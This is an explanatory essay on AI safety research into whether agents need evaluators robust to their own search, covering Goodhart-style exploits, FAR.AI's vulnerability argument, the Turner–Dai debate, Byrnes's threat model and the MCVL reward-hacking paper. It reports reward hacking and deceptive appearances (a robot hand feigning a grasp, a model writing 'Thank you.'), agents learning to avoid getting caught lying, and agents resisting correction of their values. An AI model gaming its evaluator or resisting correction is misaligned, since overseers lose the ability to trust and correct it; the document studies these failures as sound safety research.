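If nobody can observe the true outcome, a gold model can stand in for it, as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. This test shows whether the proxy's scores diverge from the gold model's under optimisation. It can't reveal errors that the two share, and models with similar designs and training data may share many. Human judges can also share the proxy's errors. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball when it wasn't. A gold model trained on the same judgements would also have given this behaviour a high score.

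The worst-case formula requires no true outcomes once r is known, but estimating r requires some. Training new policies against the same evaluator can reveal a problem without any true outcomes. If the new policies score equally high but behave very differently, the evaluator does not determine which behaviour is right, and a person can inspect the differences. Policies that all behave alike may still be exploiting the same error.

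## Does a safe agent need an evaluator that withstands its own search?

An evaluator that passes a test with 1,000 candidates may still fail with a billion, and a capable agent may search harder than anyone did in testing. Some AI safety researchers conclude that such an agent is safe only if its evaluator has no serious error that the agent's planning could find. Others think the problem comes from one particular way of building agents, and that a better-designed agent would not search for such errors.

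### The argument and its premises

Suppose an AI system has the task of producing as many diamonds as possible. A planner proposes plans, an evaluator predicts how many diamonds each plan would yield, and the system carries out the plan with the highest score. The argument runs as follows:

1. The evaluator is a learned function, so it has errors.
2. A stronger planner considers more plans.
3. Some plans score highly only because of the errors.
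4. A planner that takes the highest score will therefore choose one of them.

With ten options at each of twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ possible plans. Suppose one plan in a billion scores far higher than any sound plan but would produce no diamonds. A planner that compares 1,000 random plans has about a one-in-a-million chance of finding one, but a planner that compares ten billion will almost certainly find one and choose it. A search that moves towards higher scores may need far fewer comparisons to find one.

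Strong evidence shows that learned evaluators have errors that optimisation can find. Go programs lose to opponents that steer them into positions they misjudge, and language models trained on step rewards learned to write "Thank you." instead of a solution.

The inference from an inflated score to a bad outcome is less secure. A plan can be good even if its score is too high, as in the earlier example with normally distributed errors. The argument must therefore also assume that some errors are larger than the differences in true value between plans, and that the planner can reach plans with those errors. This held in the gold-model experiment and in many offline robot tasks, but mostly not in small chess endgames. Extending the assumption to a planner in the open world, which has far more possible plans than any of these tasks offer, is an extrapolation.

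An agent that samples plans instead of always taking the top-scoring one can still be misled by a large scoring error. Suppose 10,000 sound plans score 10 and one faulty plan scores 30. If the agent picks each plan with probability proportional to e^score, it still picks the faulty one more than 99.99% of the time. Capping the scores creates ties among the plans that reach the cap. If ten faulty plans reach it for every sound one, a random choice among them picks a faulty plan ten times out of eleven.

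### Will better systems still have exploitable errors?

FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) against relying on the possibility that more capable evaluators will stop making errors of this size. Most proposals for making an AI system act as its designers intend use a helper system, such as a reward model, to train or check the main one. If the helper has exploitable errors, the main system may learn to exploit them.

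The evidence came partly from image recognition, where researchers had worked on defences for almost a decade. The best classifiers labelled 91% of ordinary test images correctly. One of the strongest defences could guarantee a correct label for 77.8% of images after a tiny alteration, but for only 54.6% after an alteration three times as large, though still invisible to people. That was lower than the 62% accuracy of a 2012 network on unaltered images. Defences also tended to lower accuracy on ordinary images, so the most accurate system at any time may be one of the easier ones to attack.

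FAR.AI researchers took part in the attack on KataGo. They chose Go because they expected programs designed to resist an opponent to be unusually hard to exploit.

The risk also depends on how much the main system gains from the helper's errors. FAR.AI rated the risk high when the main system is trained to get a high score from the helper, and low to medium when it only imitates recorded behaviour. The rating was also low to medium when the helper inspects a finished system, because its verdict isn't used to train the system. But if developers change the training and retrain after every failed inspection, they gradually select systems that pass.

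In March 2023, FAR.AI gave subjective estimates of a 20% chance that someone would solve the problem before AI transforms the economy, a 45% chance that someone would solve it afterwards and a 35% chance that nobody ever would. "Solved" means only that nobody can exploit a system in practice to cause a catastrophe. Researchers have since beaten defended Go programs, which fits the pessimistic view, but those results come from the same line of research, so they are not independent support.

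Cryptography gives some reason to hope that an evaluator can be made to withstand attack. Codebreakers defeated one cipher after another for decades, but the Advanced Encryption Standard, adopted in 2001, has held up ever since. People can also correct a helper system while the main system trains, if they notice the exploit and respond quickly enough. Even so, FAR.AI put most of its hope in methods that would still work when some of their parts have exploitable errors.

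### An agent that does not look for the errors

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, is even more pessimistic about evaluators. He is about 95% confident that nobody will train one that is secure against a planner of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the evaluator is somewhat more intelligent than the planner. But he denies that a safe agent needs one. He thinks the difficulty comes from making an agent aim for a high score, and that it would arise even with a goal as simple as picking flowers. He takes this as a sign that the design is at fault rather than the goal.

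He illustrates this with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. In one version the boy cares about doing whatever his mother would rate as hard work, and in the other he cares about working hard. At first both boys behave alike. As the first boy learns more about his mother, he notices that she gives higher ratings to plans that involve time near the gym teacher, because she is attracted to the teacher, so he spends more time there. If he became intelligent enough, he might find a string of symbols that raises her rating from the usual 8 or 9 to ten million. The second boy has no reason to look for such a string, because writing it would not involve hard work.

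The second boy still plans and compares his options. In Turner's longer version of the story, his friends are talking about a video game before class. He predicts that the talk will distract him during maths and he will learn less, so he walks off to discuss the homework with someone. He picks a good plan from a few ordinary ones, without searching for the plan he would rate highest of all. With so few options, selecting for errors has little effect.

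Turner's distinction is clearest when the agent can foresee the deception. Suppose the agent predicts that a plan will produce no diamonds but make the evaluator report a million. An agent that aims for high reports will choose the plan, and one that aims for diamonds will reject it. But if both agents wrongly predict that the plan will produce diamonds, both may choose it. Turner accepts that an agent with good values can be deceived, especially by someone who sets out to do it, but he claims that the agent will not direct its own search towards plans that would deceive it.

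How to train such an agent is an open question. Turner objects to the finished agent's motives, not to using an evaluator's scores in training to instil an interest in diamonds. But training can also exploit an evaluator's errors. The language model that wrote "Thank you." did not need to aim at fooling its reward model, because the training algorithm reinforced whatever scored highly. Nobody has trained one agent to value an outcome and another to value high evaluations of that outcome, then compared them as their ability to plan increased, so Turner's alternative is a conjecture, supported mainly by his account of how people think.

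### Would it lose to an agent that maximises?

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes about AI safety, objected that an agent that gives up maximising may lose to one that keeps doing it. If two agents start with equal abilities and resources and compete economically, the one that searches more thoroughly for the best plan should do better. Careful developers would then have a safe agent that could not compete.

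Turner thinks an agent should leave large parts of the plan space unexplored instead of relying on an evaluator that withstands its own search. An agent that searches every possible plan must also consider the plans most likely to mislead it, so it has to spend effort protecting its evaluator from that search. An agent that can reason about its own planning would foresee that an exhaustive search is likely to return a misleading plan, and would choose another method.

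Dai replied that the agent is still maximising over the plans it does consider, and that some of those may also be misleading. People consider only a few plans at a time, yet they fall for scams and invent destructive ideologies. Turner pointed out that many such cases involve other people who are trying to deceive. Dai answered that some dangerous ideas come from people sincerely trying to answer hard questions, and Turner said this had raised his estimate of how common such ideas are. Dai also noted that an AI system as capable as a whole society might need to search as much as that society does, and so might come across as many dangerous ideas.

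Experiments on narrower tasks partly support both Turner and Dai. The maths searches with a faulty verifier support Turner, because the wide search did worse than unguided sampling. The chess endgames support Dai, because more search usually corrected the evaluator's mistakes. Who is right therefore seems to depend on whether further search corrects the evaluator's errors or selects for them. Neither had data on long plans in the open world.

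### Danger from an agent that works as designed

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, sees the main danger elsewhere. In *My AGI Threat Model*, he describes a system with three learned parts (a world model, a value function and a planner) and a reward function supplied by the programmers. Byrnes expects future general-purpose AI to look roughly like this because the design extends existing systems such as MuZero and because he believes the brain works similarly.

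The value function in this design scores a plan by the concepts it contains. Byrnes has compared this to looking up a positive or negative number for each concept in a table and adding the numbers up. Suppose eating candy counts for 5 and standing up while tired counts for −3. The plan of getting up to eat the candy then scores 2, and the agent carries it out. Something like TD learning sets the numbers from past rewards.

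The learned value function can differ from the reward function for several reasons. One is that the two take different inputs. A reward function might check only whether a maths answer is correct, while the value function also assigns a value to ideas that were never rewarded or punished, such as altering the reward function. Past rewards can also fit more than one lesson. If an agent loses reward whenever people catch it lying, it may learn to avoid lying or to avoid getting caught. TD learning can also credit the wrong cause, as when a person on a date mistakes the first symptoms of flu for love. Finally, an agent that learns to do "what the programmer wants" may later realise that the programmer's wishes conflict, which leaves its goal unclear.

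The reward function may in turn differ from what the designers intended. The designers have to express their aims in code, and that code can give wrong answers in unusual cases. They may also reward curiosity to help the system learn, and the system may then pursue novelty for its own sake.

A plan may harm people without fooling the value function. The world model may predict the plan's consequences correctly, and the value function may score them exactly as it learned to. Byrnes regards this ordinary operation as the central danger. He thinks a separate planning agent with its own goals could also develop inside the world model, but he considers this unlikely and easier to prevent.

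If Byrnes is right, an evaluator that withstands search is not enough. A value function could accurately predict future reward for every possible plan and still lead the agent to choose a harmful one, because the reward was wrong. Experiments support parts of his account, showing that value functions generalise badly and that imperfect rewards lead to unwanted behaviour. The full scenario remains conjecture. It requires a system that learns a broad understanding of the world, acquires long-term goals and resists correction that would interfere with them. He compares this resistance to a person leaving their phone across the room so that a later impulse to check it can't disrupt their work.

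### Using present values to judge new experience

An agent that keeps learning also keeps changing its value function. If it accidentally finds a way to collect reward without doing its task, it learns from that experience to do so again. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) tests a method that uses the agent's present values to decide which experiences to learn from. The idea is older, but the paper reports that nobody had made it work with standard value-based learning.

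Their method, MCVL, wraps around a learner that stores past transitions, such as Double DQN or TD3. Alongside the value function Q it trains a model R̂ of the rewards observed so far. It treats each new transition in four steps:

1. If the observed reward is close to R̂'s prediction, it stores the transition.
2. Otherwise it makes two copies of the learner and trains both for the same number of updates, one on the stored data alone and one with the new transition added to every batch.
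3. It runs the two resulting policies for n steps from the same starting states and gives each the score R̂(s₀, a₀) + γR̂(s₁, a₁) + … + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ), using the agent's present R̂ and Q.
4. It stores the transition if the policy trained with it scores at least as high as the other. If not, it discards the transition and restarts the episode.

Suppose R̂ has learned that each upward movement of a box earns a reward of 1, and the agent then presses an unfamiliar button that gives a reward of 5. The copy trained without this experience moves the box up eight times, while the copy trained with it mostly presses the button and moves the box up twice. If R̂ predicts zero reward for pressing the button, the copies score about 8 and 2, so the agent discards the experience. The copy that presses the button would score higher if the agent used the observed rewards instead.

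Training both copies for several updates is essential. A version that compared the policy before and after a single update did not reliably prevent the exploit, because by the time the policy changed, Q and R̂ already assigned high values to the new behaviour.

Opryshko and colleagues used four grid worlds and three simulated robots, each with a false source of reward.

| Task | Intended behaviour | False reward |
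|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Move a box upwards | A cell that pays 5 but leads the agent to move the box down |
| Absent Supervisor | Avoid a forbidden shortcut | The shortcut has no penalty when the supervisor is away |
| Tomato Watering | Water dry tomatoes | A bucket that makes every tomato look watered |
| Rocks and Diamonds | Collect diamonds, not rocks | A switch that makes each rock pay 10 |
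| Reacher | Move an arm to a target | A hidden button that pays 50 |
| Ant | Walk forward | A sensor fault that rewards hard impacts at speed |
| HalfCheetah | Run forward | A sensor fault that rewards a low front end at speed |

The ordinary learners exploited the false rewards. With MCVL, the agent's final performance was comparable to that of a learner trained on the true reward in all seven tasks, over ten runs of each. The agent also kept improving, and on the robots it did much better than a policy that stopped learning after the initial training. Discarding every transition with a surprising reward worked less well in Box Moving, because some of those transitions were useful.

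In another comparison, Opryshko and colleagues removed the check and trained the agent on the predictions of a reward model frozen after its initial training. The agent performed as well as the learner with the true reward in five of the seven tasks, so a reward model trained on honest data was often enough protection. In Absent Supervisor, however, performance collapsed without the check. In one run with the Ant, the policy found errors in the frozen model, and the predicted return rose far above anything the robot could achieve while true performance collapsed.

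If each trained copy's score is within ε of its true expected return, the method guarantees that the agent rejects any transition that would lower the true return by more than 2ε and never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2ε. Each score is wrong by at most ε, so the difference between the two scores is wrong by at most 2ε.

When the policies run in the true environment, ε is at most

(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) × (largest error in R̂) + γⁿ × (largest error in Q).

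Suppose γ = 0.99, R̂ is wrong by up to 0.1 and Q by up to 30. The bound on ε is about 22 with 50 steps and about 13 with 200, because the longer run relies less on Q. Even with 200 steps, the agent could accept an experience that lowers the true return by 25. For comparison, a reward of 1 at every step would give a return of 100. Opryshko and colleagues expect smaller errors in practice, because the same mistakes affect both scores and partly cancel.

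This guarantee requires the evaluator to be accurate only on the two policies being compared, not on every possible plan. Those policies come from further training on stored experience rather than a free search for whatever R̂ and Q score highly, so MCVL limits how strongly the evaluator is optimised against. Its results are consistent with the view that an agent does not need a perfectly robust evaluator, at least in small tasks, but they do not test Turner's proposal for agents with values of their own.

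The results depend on favourable conditions, including initial data without exploits. In the grid worlds, the agent collected this data in versions of the tasks with the false reward removed. For the robots, random movements were enough, because they rarely triggered the faults. In Box Moving, 300 steps of initial training protected every run, but without any the agent behaved like the ordinary learner. The scoring runs used the true dynamics of each task, though a learned model worked equally well in one further test in Box Moving. In Tomato Watering, MCVL succeeded only when the researchers supplied a model whose predictions the bucket did not distort. Training the robots took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as without the checks.

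Some changes of scene weakened the protection. Raising the number of supervisors on the screen from one to ten made detection less consistent, although the task stayed the same. The reward model's predictions had become inaccurate in the unfamiliar scene. MCVL also offers no protection if the initial rewards are misleading. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent learned to collect bonuses repeatedly without following the course. An evaluator that had already learned to assign high value to those bonuses would score this behaviour highly.

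Such an evaluator could also block its own correction. Suppose the agent in the box example had first learned that the button was worth 5, and the designers then changed its reward to 0. Training on the new reward would produce a policy that presses the button less often. The agent would score that policy lower under its present values, so it would discard the experience. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that a badly calibrated evaluator can entrench bad preferences. Byrnes fears a similar resistance to correction, although here it would come from the rule meant to keep the agent safe.
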